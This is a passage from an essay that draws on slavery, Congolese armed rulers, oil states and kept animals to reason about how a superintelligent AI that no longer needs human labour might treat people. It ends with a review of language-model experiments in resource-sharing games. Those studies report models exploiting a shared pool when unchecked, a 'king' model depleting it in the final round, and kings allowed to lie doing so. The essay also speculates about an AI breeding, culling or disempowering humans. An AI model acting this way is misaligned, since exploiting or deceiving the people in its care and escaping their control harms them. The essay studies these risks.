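Another economic historian, Richard Steckel, found evidence that changed the argument about diet. The law that banned imports still let owners ship slaves between American ports, but to prevent smuggling it required captains to list every slave on board by name, age, sex, height and colour. *Fluctuations in a Dreadful Childhood* (Steckel, 2004) uses 27,580 of these lists, which cover 146,168 people.

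Children who eat too little or are often ill grow slowly, so their heights are a good record of their health. The table shows the percentile where the average height of enslaved people falls on modern height standards. At a percentile of 0.3, about 997 out of 1,000 people of the same age and sex would be taller.

| Age | Males | Females |
|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 5–9 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 10–14 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
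| 15–19 | 3.0 | 15.8 |
| 23–49 | 16.9 | 24.7 |

Steckel (1985), in *Dimensions and Determinants of Early Childhood Health and Mortality Among American Slaves*, reports that enslaved three-year-olds were shorter than twentieth-century children in the slums of Lagos or the cities of Bangladesh. Populations with such short children nearly always have very short adults too, but these children began to catch up after they started work at about ten. Work uses energy, so Steckel infers that owners must have improved the children's diet by more than the work required.

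Before *A Peculiar Population* (Steckel 1986), historians had mostly argued about what a typical working adult ate. The paper concluded that health and nutrition varied most by age, with workers "remarkably well fed" and children very poorly nourished. Fogel and Engerman were therefore at least partly right about field hands. But the profit motive that led owners to feed field hands well also gave them a reason to underfeed children.

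Steckel tested this by estimating what an owner would have earned by giving children more pork, the main source of the protein they lacked. Even if the better diet halved child deaths and let children start work at eight, the return would have been only 1.2 percent a year, compared with the 10 percent Fogel and Engerman had estimated for buying a slave.

*Optimal food allocation in a slave economy* (Rees, Komlos and colleagues, 2003) models the same decision in general terms. In the model, an owner chooses how much to feed a slave at each age to maximise his own wealth. Feeding a worker increases output now, while feeding a child increases what that person can produce later. If cotton becomes more expensive relative to food, the owner has a reason to feed workers more so that they can work harder. If slaves become more expensive relative to food, he has a reason to give more food to people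 who are still growing.

Children can lose out when an owner feeds people for profit. If the owner can earn 10 percent a year elsewhere, a dollar spent on feeding a five-year-old must bring in $2.59 when the child is fifteen to match that. If three in ten such children die before then, each survivor must bring in about $3.70. A dollar spent on feeding a field hand needs to bring in only $1.10 after one year. Underfeeding children is also less costly to the owner if a good diet in adolescence restores much of the lost height.

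Philip Coelho and Robert McGuire argued in 2000 that diseases such as hookworm explain the stunting better than owners withholding food. But Steckel thinks it unlikely that the disease environment improved just when children started work. The shipping lists might exaggerate the recovery if traders chose unusually tall young adults to sell, but that would not explain why the young children were so short.

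Steckel also examined whether owners adjusted their treatment of children as prices changed. The historian Eugene Genovese had described planters as aristocrats who cared more about custom than profit, in which case prices should have had little effect. Steckel compared the heights of children born in the same year but measured at successive ages to estimate how fast children grew in each of 39 years. Growth was faster about three years after slaves became more expensive relative to pork, and slower after wet weather, which probably spread disease. Cotton prices did not have the effect the model predicts.

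The evidence suggests that the children's growth depended partly on the price they would fetch, though thirty-nine years is a small sample and most of the evidence comes from children who were already working.

### What profit did to mothers and families

The damage to children's health often began before birth. Steckel (1985), in *Estimating Neonatal Mortality Rates from the Heights of Children*, estimates that enslaved newborns weighed about 5.1 pounds on average and concludes that earlier estimates of infant mortality were too low.

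Plantation records show that enslaved women's cotton-picking fell gradually as birth approached, dropped sharply in the last week, and rose rapidly within a month of the birth. On the three cotton plantations with the most credible records, babies born in the worst six months of the year were about five times as likely to be stillborn or die within a month as those born in the other six. Steckel suggests that hard work and poor diet during pregnancy caused many of these deaths. Mothers who returned to the fields also had less time to breastfeed, so babies got starchy and often contaminated food too early.

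Larger plantations were more dangerous for babies who survived the first month. The estimated chance of dying before their first birthday rose from 8.4 percent on a plantation with 75 slaves to 13.8 percent on one with 200. Disease may have spread more easily there, and a mother's time in the fields may have been worth more to the owner. The death rate was lower on sugar plantations than on cotton plantations, contrary to what Tadman's argument would suggest, but Steckel had records from only one sugar plantation.

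Owners lost money when babies died, so ignorance probably explains some of these deaths. Doctors of the time recommended starchy food for infants, and nobody understood how much harm alcohol and tobacco did in pregnancy. A superintelligence would not make those mistakes. It could save many babies while giving up little, but it could also calculate more accurately when a mother's work was worth more to it than her child's life.

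Self-interest gave owners little reason to support people who were too old to work. When Virginia made it easier to free slaves in 1782, it required owners to keep supporting anyone over 45 whom they freed. Lawmakers evidently expected some owners to free people in order to stop feeding them.

Population growth did not keep families together either, because it gave owners more people to sell or move. Virginia supplied nearly a quarter of the enslaved people on the shipping lists and received fewer than one in a hundred. Steckel reports that the lists include nearly one in five of the enslaved people who moved between regions, so more than 700,000 people must have moved, and many of them never saw their relatives again.

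### Armed groups that settle and tax

Slave-owners had the law behind them, but some rulers rely on their own weapons. *On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2020) tests Olson's theory of the stationary bandit using evidence about such rulers from eastern Congo, where the central government lost control of large areas in the 1990s.

His surveyors reconstructed the history of 239 villages and their 411 mining sites for each year from 1995 to 2013. The mines were on average ten hours' walk from the villages. The surveyors spent a week in each village, interviewing six to eight households in private and training local people who knew its history. They asked who had controlled the village and its mines, what taxes they had collected, and when attacks had taken place. Memories can be wrong, so they compared the accounts and tried to resolve the differences before leaving.

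In 2000, Sony's announcement of the PlayStation 2 set off a rush for coltan, a mineral used in electronics. Its price rose from $90 to $590 a kilogram, then collapsed at the end of the year. Events in the mining villages did not cause the price swing, so it was close to a natural experiment. Coltan is bulky and hard to hide, since a miner produces about 20 kilograms a day and most of it leaves by air. Armed groups settled at coltan mines, especially those near airstrips, where they taxed the output and provided security.

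The price of gold rose later, but gold was hard to tax because a miner finds only a few grams a day and can swallow them. Armed groups settled in the villages where miners' families lived and spent their money, charged for permits to work in the mines, and taxed trade in the food markets. In both cases, the groups adapted their rule to what they could tax.

The competition for mines was violent. The share of coltan areas attacked rose 65 percentage points from 1999 to 2000, compared with 25 points in gold areas. A settled ruler may protect villagers from other bandits, but the villagers may first have to live through the fight over who will rule them.

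### Whether the villagers gained

Sánchez de la Sierra estimated how well people lived by combining records of cattle purchases, weddings and people moving into each village. He compared villages that had no settled ruler with villages under militias, Congolese army units or outside armed groups, many of which represented foreign ethnic interests. The army units were officially there to protect people, but their members ran tax rackets.

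Compared with having no settled ruler, militia rule was associated with a welfare score 0.24 standard deviations higher, and army rule with one 0.32 higher. Villagers were no better off under outside groups, even though these groups had the bandit's reason to protect production and provided security at the mines in 62 percent of years, nearly as often as militias and the army did. The outside groups may have taken whatever extra the villagers produced.

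Armed groups may prefer villages that are already getting richer, which would make their rule look better than it was. Sánchez de la Sierra therefore studied a 2003 peace agreement under which many groups left their villages at about the same time. By this estimate, militia rule raised the welfare score by 0.71 standard deviations, and outside groups still had no reliable effect. The method assumes that the agreement affected these villages differently from the others only because the armed groups left, which is hard to prove.

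He thinks militias and the army did better because they cared somewhat about the population. In his model, a ruler values both its own income and people's welfare, and people gain more when the ruler gives their welfare more weight. This would support Greenblatt's view that even slight concern can matter a great deal.

The details fit this explanation less well. The gains under militias came mainly from regional militias, which villagers regarded as legitimate in only 20 percent of cases, compared with 17 percent for outside groups. Village militias had much closer ties to the people but brought no clear gain, perhaps because they were too weak to protect anyone. *On the origins of the state* (Sanchez de la Sierra 2017), which summarizes an earlier version of the study, reports gains only under local popular militias. Both versions report no gain under outside groups, so that finding is more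 secure than the explanation for it.

### What happened when the taxes stopped

Other evidence from Congo supports the claim that a ruler's restraint depends on the income it expects in future. By 2009, rebels were taxing, administering and protecting many remote villages. A military operation then stopped them from collecting taxes there. *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* (Henn, Mastaki Mugaruka and colleagues, 2025) found that the rebels began plundering the villagers they had taxed.

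This did not happen where the government negotiated with the rebels instead, although negotiating encouraged new rebel groups to form. The result is what Thompson's model predicts for a keeper that stops expecting future income from people. It also suggests that if people cut off an AI's future gains from them but leave it able to attack, they may remove its reason to hold back.

Easy income could also make armed groups do less for people. When the price of coltan rose, groups that could tax it at the mine closed the tax offices and courts they ran in the villages where miners' families lived. Sánchez de la Sierra calls this an administration "resource curse". A court had been worth running when it helped a group tax local trade, but taxing sacks of coltan took much less effort.

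### Governments that live on oil

Political scientists make a similar argument about governments with oil. A government that depends on taxes needs people to work and pay, so those people can demand a say in how it spends the money. A government that owns a large oil industry can keep taxes low, buy support and pay for a bigger police force without the public's agreement.

Michael Ross studied 113 states between 1971 and 1997 in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). He found that states that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he accounted for income and several other factors. He also found some evidence that low taxes, government spending and stronger security forces helped explain the link.

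Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo replied in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that older differences between countries may explain the link between oil and authoritarianism. The Gulf monarchies, for example, were not democracies before they found oil. Haber and Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods, in some cases from 1800, to see whether each became less democratic as its income from oil and minerals rose. They found no such general tendency, and some of their results pointed the other way.

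In 2014, Jørgen Andersen and Ross answered that oil's effect on democracy depends on the period. Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries, so oil did little to make rulers less dependent on taxpayers. Andersen and Ross found that oil did hinder democracy after governments took control of the industry. That fits both sets of results, but the dispute continues. Oil doesn't destroy every democracy, since Norway was already one when it found oil in 1969 and remains one today.

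A government that can ignore its people may still be generous to them. Kuwait gives its citizens free health care and education, but most residents are foreigners, who receive much less. In Equatorial Guinea, oil made average income very high by African standards while much of the population stayed poor. Oil income allowed either outcome, and the difference depended largely on how the rulers chose to use it.

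### When nobody needs workers

Jan Kulveit and colleagues apply a similar argument to AI in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people could lose control of their future without any AI seizing power. Firms, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, buy things, pay taxes and fight. If AI can fill most of these roles at lower cost, institutions that still rely on people will tend to lose out to those that don't.

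A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits, for example, would have less reason to represent its citizens. The paper also predicts that people's loss of influence in one area would lead to losses in others. AI-run firms could use their wealth to influence laws, while AI-written news and entertainment could make people more willing to accept the change. In this case, the keeper would be a set of institutions that no single person or machine controls.

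*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares AI with oil. Drago and Laine argue that powerful people and institutions invest in schools, health and roads largely because productive citizens make them richer and stronger. If AI produced the wealth instead, much of that reason would disappear. They expect firms to automate junior jobs first and then work upwards, so most people would lose their bargaining power before those at the top did. They want to give ordinary people AI tools and strengthen democratic institutions before that happens.

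Economic usefulness is not the only thing that protects people. Rich democracies spend a great deal on pensions and health care for retired people, because the elderly vote, younger people expect to grow old, and most people care about their parents. But pensioners can rely on their votes because officials, soldiers and police accept election results, and Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could replace those people too.

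People might also have AI systems of their own. A system loyal to its user could warn her that she was losing influence and help her organise with others to prevent it. Gradual disempowerment would then happen only if people ignored the warnings, or if competition was so strong that acting on them would put people at too great a disadvantage. This is a good reason to doubt that the process is inevitable, but it assumes that developers can make such systems loyal and that most people can get them.

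Governments have also invested in people for reasons other than wanting productive workers. Agustina Paglayan showed in 2021 that many governments set up mass primary schooling well before their countries became democratic. She argues that they often did so to teach obedience after internal conflict. If so, a government might keep educating people it did not need as workers for as long as it feared a revolt. But it would have much less to fear if machines did its policing. Schools designed to teach obedience also may not serve children well.

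If Haber and Menaldo are right that oil doesn't generally make governments less accountable, oil gives us less reason to expect that AI profits would. But even the richest oil state needs people to run its oil fields and staff its army, so none of these studies covers a ruler that can do without people completely.

### Revolt, flight and abolition

Slave-owners had far less power over people than a superintelligence would have. Enslaved people ran away, worked slowly and sometimes fought back. The revolt that began in the French colony of Saint-Domingue in 1791 ended slavery there and led to Haiti's independence. A large uprising in Jamaica in 1831 added to the pressure on the British Parliament, which voted to abolish slavery two years later. Owners had to take such risks into account. An AI that faced no risk of revolt could demand more from people, although it would also have less need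 to terrify them.

Abolition came from people who could overrule the owners. When Parliament abolished slavery, it paid British owners £20 million in compensation, and in the United States slavery ended only after a civil war in which about 180,000 Black soldiers fought for the Union. Most economic historians agree that American slavery was still profitable when the war began, so the owners had little financial reason to end it. People under a superintelligence could not count on an outside power to overrule it.

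The owners and rulers in this evidence were also human. Racism or anger made some owners crueller than profit required, while others may have been kinder because they liked the people they owned. Steckel thinks the heights of slave children are evidence against the historian U. B. Phillips's view that planters willingly gave up profit for their slaves' happiness. An AI might feel neither hatred nor affection, in which case costs and benefits would explain more of its behaviour than they do of a planter's.

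Above all, owners and armed groups needed human labour. Planters fed field hands well because there was no cheaper way to pick cotton, and Congolese armed groups protected mines because they relied on miners to dig. An AI with machines that did better work at lower cost would lack even these reasons to look after people.

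## What happened to animals that people had reasons to keep

People's treatment of animals is better evidence than slavery of what a keeper does when it is far more powerful than those it keeps. Slave-owners had to allow for revolt, escape and eventually abolition, while people have very little to fear from the animals they keep. People have also kept animals for more varied reasons, such as chickens for meat, horses for work, dogs for company, and zoo animals for display and conservation.

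### Meat chickens

Butler thought livestock benefited from people's need for them. If benefiting just means being numerous, the number of chickens supports his view. People kill about 74 billion chickens a year, more than ten times as many as in 1960, according to Our World in Data's *Adopting slower-growing breeds of chicken would reduce animal suffering significantly*. Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses data from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, counts 87.9 billion land animals slaughtered in 2024, mostly chickens, up 1.85 percent from 2023.

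These figures are death counts, and a meat chicken lives only about six weeks. If all 74 billion lived that long, eight to nine billion would be alive at any one time, about one for every person.

Farmers want a chicken that grows a lot of breast meat quickly on little feed. Martin Zuidhof, a poultry scientist at the University of Alberta, and his team raised three kinds of chicken on the same diet to measure breeders' progress. Two came from strains that nobody had selectively bred since 1957 and 1978, and the third was a commercial strain from 2005. At 56 days the birds weighed 905, 1,808 and 4,202 grams on average. Breast muscle now also makes up a larger share of the bird. According to *Impacts of genetic selection on satellite cell function in poultry* (2026), it accounts for nearly 18 percent of a modern bird's weight at five weeks, compared with about 9 percent in a strain from the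 1950s.

In *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens* (2008), Knowles, Kestin and colleagues examined how well chickens raised for meat could walk. Trained vets visited 176 British flocks shortly before slaughter, when the birds were about 40 days old on average. They scored about 51,000 birds from 0, for a normal walk, to 5, for a bird that could not stand. They scored 27.6 percent of the birds at 3 or worse, and 3.3 percent could barely walk or could not stand at all. The true figures for Britain were probably higher, because only companies that volunteered took part.

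Birds that score 3 or worse may well be in pain. *In pursuit of a better broiler* (2022) cites experiments in which lame chickens chose feed containing painkillers, and others in which painkillers helped lame chickens walk better.

Most of the conditions that helped the birds' legs in the British flocks probably worked by slowing growth. Birds walked better if they had longer nights, when they eat less, or if their feed pellets were broken and dusty. Farmers could copy these conditions, but Knowles and colleagues expected this to reduce production.

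A breed that grows more slowly would also use more feed. *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* estimates that a bird bred to reach slaughter weight at 56 days, instead of 34 or 35, would need 27 percent more feed energy. Suppose that 5 in 100 fast-growing chicks die before slaughter and that the slower breed would save them all. Even if the chicks that died had eaten as much as the survivors, their deaths would add only about 5 percent to the feed used per bird sold, compared with 27 percent for switching to the slower breed, so unless customers pay extra, the farmer does better to keep the fast-growing breed and let some birds die.

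A farmer therefore has a reason to care about birds' legs and hearts until most birds live long enough to sell, but little reason to improve them further. A bird that limps to the feeder still gains weight. Its heart may also be under strain, because a bigger breast needs more oxygen, and in some birds the blood vessels of the lungs cannot carry the extra blood. *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality* (2026) cautions that rapid growth does not inevitably cause heart failure.

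*Effects of broiler strain and stocking density on causes of death* (2026) found leg disorders in more than a tenth of the chickens in Denmark that had died or that farmers had put down, with no significant difference between types of production. This is a reason for caution about comparing breeds and blaming fast growth for bad legs, but the study covered only dead birds, so it doesn't show that the living ones walked equally well. Also, if a slower-growing breed lost half as many birds overall, and the same share of them had bad legs, then half as many birds would have died with bad legs.

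### Horses

Once people had engines, they no longer needed most of their horses. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, part of the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the horse population fell by more than 80 percent from its peak around 1910. The decline didn't require anyone to dislike horses. A horse has to be fed even on days when it doesn't work, while a tractor uses fuel only when it is running.

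Many owners sold their horses for slaughter, but the population could have fallen this far without anyone killing a healthy horse. Few horses live much beyond thirty, so if everyone had stopped breeding them in 1910, hardly any would have been left by the 1940s. A keeper could reduce the human population in the same way, even if everyone lived to old age in comfort. If women had one child each on average instead of about two, each generation would be half the size of the one before, and the third generation from now would be an eighth the size of the present one.

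The horses that remain probably have better lives on average than the working horses of 1910. Most riding horses do less work than a horse that pulled a streetcar all day, and their owners are more likely to be fond of them. This is a guess based on the kind of work they do, but it suggests that horses' welfare improved while their numbers fell sharply. The reverse happened to chickens, which are far more numerous than before and in worse health.

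The lesson, which Soares drew in his earlier post, is that an animal nobody needs survives only if somebody likes it. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence is unlikely to care about people if developers rush to build it, but we can't tell from the history of horses whether they are right.

They also point out that horses would have declined further if people had been able to buy artificial ones that were cheaper, more fun to ride and more affectionate. Someone who just enjoys riding might well switch, though this would not matter to someone who loves a particular old mare. An AI's liking for people could be of either kind.

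### Dogs

Dogs seem to be better off than any other animal that people keep. They far outnumber wolves, and many get good food, a warm house and expensive medical care from owners who love them. Yet some of the most popular breeds have serious health problems because of how people have bred them.

French Bulldogs, English Bulldogs and Pugs have very short skulls. *‘Teleonomes in Tatters’* (McGreevy, Mellor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most extreme of these dogs struggle to breathe, sleep and keep cool, and can rarely give birth without a caesarean. In a survey of more than two million British dogs in 2019, 17.6 percent belonged to flat-faced breeds, and more than half of those had severely shortened faces. On average, vets diagnose more disorders each year in flat-faced dogs than in crossbreeds. But of the thirty most common disorders, only eight were more likely in flat-faced dogs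 than in other dogs. Two were less likely, and the rest showed no clear difference.

McMillan, Bielby and colleagues (2024), in *Longevity of companion dog breeds*, used records of 584,734 British dogs to estimate how long different kinds live.

| Dogs | Median lifespan in years |
|---|---|
| All purebreds | 12.7 |
| All crossbreeds | 12.0 |
| Purebreds with medium-length faces | 12.8 |
| Purebreds with long faces | 12.1 |
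| Purebreds with flat faces | 11.2 |
| French Bulldogs | 9.8 |

Purebred dogs lived slightly longer than crossbreeds overall, so selective breeding doesn't always shorten lives. Its effect depends on what breeders select for. *Life tables of annual life expectancy and mortality for companion dogs* (2022), which reports earlier British figures, gives French Bulldogs a life expectancy of only 4.5 years. That figure is probably too low, because the breed had become popular so recently that most of these dogs were young.

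None of this put buyers off. The BBC broadcast a documentary about the health of pedigree dogs in 2008, but in 2018 *Consequences and Management of Canine Brachycephaly in Veterinary Practice* reported that British registrations of French Bulldogs had risen by 3,104 percent since 2007.

Owners' affection did not prevent this, partly because people choose a dog before they love it. A buyer picks a puppy with an appealing face, and breeders produce more puppies like it. The owner then becomes attached to the dog and pays for its operations, but nothing can give it a normal skull. Many owners and vets also regard noisy breathing as normal for these breeds. McGreevy and colleagues add that vets earn money from treating the illnesses, which gives them less reason to discourage the breeding.

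An AI that was fond of people could do something similar. It might look after everyone already alive but select the next generation to be the kinds of people it found most pleasant or least trouble. *Are we the Wolves now?*, a speculative post about humans under AI control, suggests that it might favour people who were obedient, calm or specialised for certain tasks, or who had smaller bodies that needed less food. The post offers no evidence that an AI would want this.

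Breeding people would be slow. Zuidhof explains that chickens changed quickly because they mature fast and have many young, about 120 a year for a hen and nearly 1,000 for a cock. If breeders bred one generation of chickens a year between 1957 and 2005, the same number of human generations would take about 1,200 years. An AI might not mind waiting, and it could make similar changes much sooner by editing genes.

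### Zoo animals

In February 2014, Copenhagen Zoo killed a healthy young giraffe called Marius, dissected him in front of visitors and fed much of the meat to its lions. Other zoos had offered to take him. The zoo belonged to a European breeding programme meant to keep its giraffes genetically varied, and Marius's genes were already common in it. The zoo argued that letting animals mate and raise their young was better for them than contraception, even though this meant killing some of the offspring later.

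The programme was meant to maintain a healthy population of giraffes, and another giraffe like Marius would have taken up space without helping. An AI that wanted humanity to survive might reason the same way. If it had room for ten thousand people and wanted as much genetic variety as possible, it would have little use for a fourth child from the same family. Most people who say they want humanity to survive also want the people they know to survive, but an AI could easily want humanity to survive without caring which people do.

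Most zoo animals are in no such danger, and many live longer than they would in the wild. *Comparative analyses of longevity and senescence reveal variable survival benefits* (2016) found that this is generally true of mammals. Zoos extend life most for species that mature early and are often killed by predators. Species that mature late and have few young gain less, and some live slightly shorter lives in zoos.

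Elephants are the best-known example. In 2008, Ros Clubb and colleagues reported that female elephants in European zoos died much younger than those in a Kenyan national park or in Myanmar's timber camps, where elephants haul logs. The 2016 comparison supports their finding that zoo elephants do badly. *Causes and Correlates of Calf Mortality in Captive Asian Elephants (Elephas maximus)* (2012) also found relatively few stillbirths and early deaths in the Myanmar camps. So elephants kept for work seem to have survived better than those kept for display.

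Timber elephants spend much of their free time feeding in the forest, which may matter more than the work, so we shouldn't conclude that the work was good for them. The camps also did lasting harm to the elephants they took from the wild. *Differences in age-specific mortality between wild-caught and captive-born Asian elephants* (2018) estimates that capture shortened these elephants' median lifespan by at least three years compared with elephants born in the camps, and by more than seven in less favourable conditions.

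Lifespan is only a rough guide to welfare. Researchers use it partly because they have little else to compare. According to *Scientific and Ethical Issues in Exporting Welfare Findings to Different Animal Subpopulations*, when Clubb and Georgia Mason examined several signs of elephants' welfare in 2002, only death rates clearly differed between zoos and other settings in the data available for both. Animals can also live long despite poor health. King penguins in zoos live to a median age of nearly 21, compared with 13.5 in the wild, but *Lifestyle change accelerates epigenetic ageing in King penguins* (2026) found that chemical marks on the zoo penguins' DNA change faster with age, as if their bodies were ageing more quickly. They can still live longer because zoos protect them from hunger and predators.

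### Why treatment sometimes improved

Some kept animals are much better off than they used to be. *Survival improvements of marine mammals in zoological institutions mirror historical advances* (2023) followed harbour seals, California sea lions, polar bears and bottlenose dolphins. Before 1990, 22 to 51 percent died in their first year, depending on the species. Between 2005 and 2020, 8 to 26 percent did.

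Better care seems to explain much of this, but it is hard to say why zoos provided it. When a sea lion pup dies, the zoo loses an attraction and its staff are probably upset, so both money and sympathy gave zoos a reason to keep pups alive. To tell which matters more, we need cases where kindness reduces the keeper's income.

Chickens come close to being such a case. The five companies in the British survey sold into the same market, but at one of them only 8.5 percent of birds walked badly on the vets' first visits, against 22.7 to 29.7 percent at the other four. So a company could prevent some lameness and stay in business. Treatment can even be profitable, as when a farmer gives antibiotics to a sick flock. In the survey, flocks that had received extra antibiotics walked better, probably because the drugs cured infections that affect the legs.

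But slower growth would improve welfare the most, and it conflicts with profit. Farmers have little reason to make such a change unless customers pay for it or a law requires it. The European Union, for example, banned barren battery cages for laying hens from 2012. Farmers had used the cages because they were cheap, and they had to stop because voters and politicians who did not own the hens objected.

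Courts and other bodies have begun to act on flat-faced dogs too. In 2023 a tribunal in New South Wales ruled that an English Bulldog puppy with severe breathing problems did not meet the standard of quality that Australian consumer law guarantees. The ruling treated the puppy as faulty goods, so the law directly protected the buyer. In June 2026 the state's veterinary board told vets to record such breathing problems clearly and not to excuse them as normal for the breed. In Britain, a parliamentary group launched a test in November 2025 of whether a dog can do ten basic things, such as breathe quietly at rest. It is too early to say whether any of this will change how people breed dogs.

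Sympathy motivated many of these changes, but it helped animals more when people turned it into rules that keepers had to obey. The 2008 documentary moved many viewers, but French Bulldogs still became more popular. People under a superintelligence would have nobody to enforce such rules for them.

### How far the comparison holds

Chickens had no influence on how human beings turned out, whereas people are building AI and so have a chance to give it some concern for humans before it becomes powerful. This advantage may be the most important difference between the two cases. It is limited because training can give a system goals that its developers did not intend, and once the system is beyond their control, having built it gives them no hold over it.

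People can also talk, so an AI that cared about them could ask them what was wrong, and it would make fewer mistakes than a well-meaning dog owner. A hen cannot explain that her legs hurt, so researchers have to watch how she walks and which feed she chooses. But ignorance is only part of what went wrong with animals, because knowing about a problem doesn't give a keeper a reason to solve it. The industry already knew that fast growth damaged birds' legs when Knowles and colleagues published their figures in 2008.

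Unlike animals, people can offer a deal, but Thompson's models suggest that this helps only while the AI wants something it can't easily take. People also understand what is happening to them, and they might hide things from a keeper or plan against it. This could win them better terms from a weak keeper, but a strong one might supervise them more closely or breed people who were less likely to object.

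The animals' keepers were human and capable of sympathy, yet they still raise billions of birds in conditions that leave many lame. An AI with no sympathy might treat people worse. But much of what animals suffer comes from particular human tastes. An AI has no appetite for meat, and there is no special reason to expect it to share the human liking for flat-faced pets. It would probably still support the traits it uses and neglect the rest, as human keepers do, because this requires only that the keeper wants something and has limited resources.

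Technology may be the biggest problem for the comparison. If people learn to grow the same meat more cheaply without a bird, they will have no reason to keep meat chickens, just as most owners had no reason to keep a horse once they had a tractor. On this view, a superintelligence is unlikely to factory-farm humans permanently, and the long-term danger is that it stops keeping them.

This is a good argument about the long run, but so far technology has had the opposite effect on chickens. Better breeding, feed and housing made chicken cheap, so people ate more of it, and the number of birds grew more than tenfold in about sixty years. Breeders may now be close to the limit. *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* estimates that the fastest growth a chicken's body could manage would bring slaughter forward by only 1.2 days and save 8 percent of the feed.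 That gives the industry more reason to look for a replacement for chickens, but it hasn't found one that can compete on price. So a keeper can exploit a species on a growing scale for generations before finding a better replacement.

The argument also applies only when the keeper wants something the animal produces. People keep pet dogs for the dogs themselves, and zoos want live elephants, so a substitute would not satisfy either. If an AI valued living people for their own sake, better technology would not lead it to stop keeping them, but would help it produce the kind of people it liked and decide how many it needed. Dogs and zoo animals are therefore a closer comparison than chickens for an AI that no longer needs human labour.

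## What tests and uses of present AI systems show

Nobody has observed an AI with decisive power over people, so no experiment can show directly how such an AI would treat them. Researchers have instead tested separate parts of the argument on language models, the systems behind chatbots. They have looked at whether a model takes less now when that brings it more later, how it treats a party that can't retaliate, and whether it would let somebody come to harm to avoid a shutdown. Companies also sell AI products that earn more the longer people keep using them.

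Nearly all the tests are games or stories that the model reads as text. A model that ruins the lake in a fishing game faces no real consequences, and it might behave differently if it did. Developers have also replaced many of the models described here with more capable ones.

### Sparing a resource for later

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the best-known test of restraint. Five copies of one language model fish in a simulated lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit, so the group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. Two other versions replace the fish with pasture and clean river water.

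Most of the fifteen models ruined the resource, many of them in the first month. GPT-4o did best, sustaining it for all twelve months in 8 of its 15 runs. Piatti and colleagues concluded that most models failed because they couldn't work out the long-term effects of their catches. The models did better when the instructions told them what would happen if everyone took too much. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishing version with three runs per model and found that large models could sustain the fish stock with or without that information, while smaller models failed without it.

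Those results are now mainly of historical interest, but the problem persists in newer models. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, ran GovSim with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a recent model, without letting the agents talk. On average, the resource lasted about three of the twelve months. Asking the agents to predict one another sometimes made things worse, because an agent that expected the others to take a lot had a reason to take its share first. Instructing each agent to work out how to divide the resource, based on the situation they all faced, made the resource last about ten months.

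In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a harder version of a fishing game, where each agent needs seven units of fish a round to stay in. When the lake was well stocked, all the agents survived all twelve rounds in 52.5 percent of runs. That rose to 75 percent when they could write binding laws and vote on them, but the improvement was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for the number of comparisons.

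GovSim is a better model of several rival AIs than of a single keeper. An agent that leaves fish in the lake may lose them to its neighbours, but a keeper without rivals would get all the benefit of its restraint, like Olson's stationary bandit.

### One agent that can take everything

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, tested a model in a role closer to a keeper's. Four copies of a model share a pool of money that starts at $120. Three of them, the "peasants", can each take up to $30 a round. The fourth, the "king", then sees what remains and can take all of it. Whatever is left doubles, up to $120, but if less than $12 is left, the pool is gone for good. Each agent's payoff for the round is a third of what it took plus a quarter of what everyone left behind.

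Borah compared this game with one among four equals and one in which a "boss" moves last but has the same $30 limit as everyone else. In a fourth version, the king can also lie to the peasants about the size of the pool. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the pool lasted all twelve rounds.

| Model | Four equals | Boss with a limit | King without a limit | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
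| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each figure comes from only five runs, so small differences mean little. Sharing among equals is also easier here than in GovSim, because the rules reward each agent for what it leaves. But across all eleven models that Borah tested, the survival rate was 72.7 percent lower with an unlimited king than among equals.

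A selfish king should have held back. Suppose the peasants take $12 each, leaving $84. A king that takes everything gets a payoff of 28 and nothing in later rounds. If it takes $24, the remaining $60 doubles back to $120, and it can get 23 every round, or 276 over the whole game. By Thompson's formula, holding back would give a higher total payoff in an endless version of this game for any king with a discount factor above about 0.18. Yet the king played by GPT-4o-mini took an average of $72.60 in the first round. The model had answered all fifty questions correctly in a separate test of how much an agent can sustainably take, so it could work out the sustainable amount but didn't act on it.

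GPT-4o's king held back, but its explanations suggest it did so for its own benefit. In the eleventh round it took about $15, explaining that a full pool would pay more in the last round. In the twelfth it took about $75, after writing that "there is no need to consider sustainability or regeneration". The theory predicts that a patient but selfish ruler will behave this way once it has no future income to protect. The peasants changed their behaviour in the last round for the same reason.

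Borah describes GPT-4o as the model closest to the human kings in an earlier laboratory experiment. GPT-4o took $17.40 in the first round, and the human kings took $18.16 on average. But the people played only once, so they could not gain later by taking less, whereas GPT-4o had eleven more rounds in which it could.

In GPT-5's runs, the pool always lasted twelve rounds with an enforced $30 limit, but fewer than four on average without it. The king and the peasants both helped deplete it. The peasants took more than their share, often reasoning that cooperation was futile when the king could take whatever they left. People who expect a keeper to seize their savings would have the same reason not to save.

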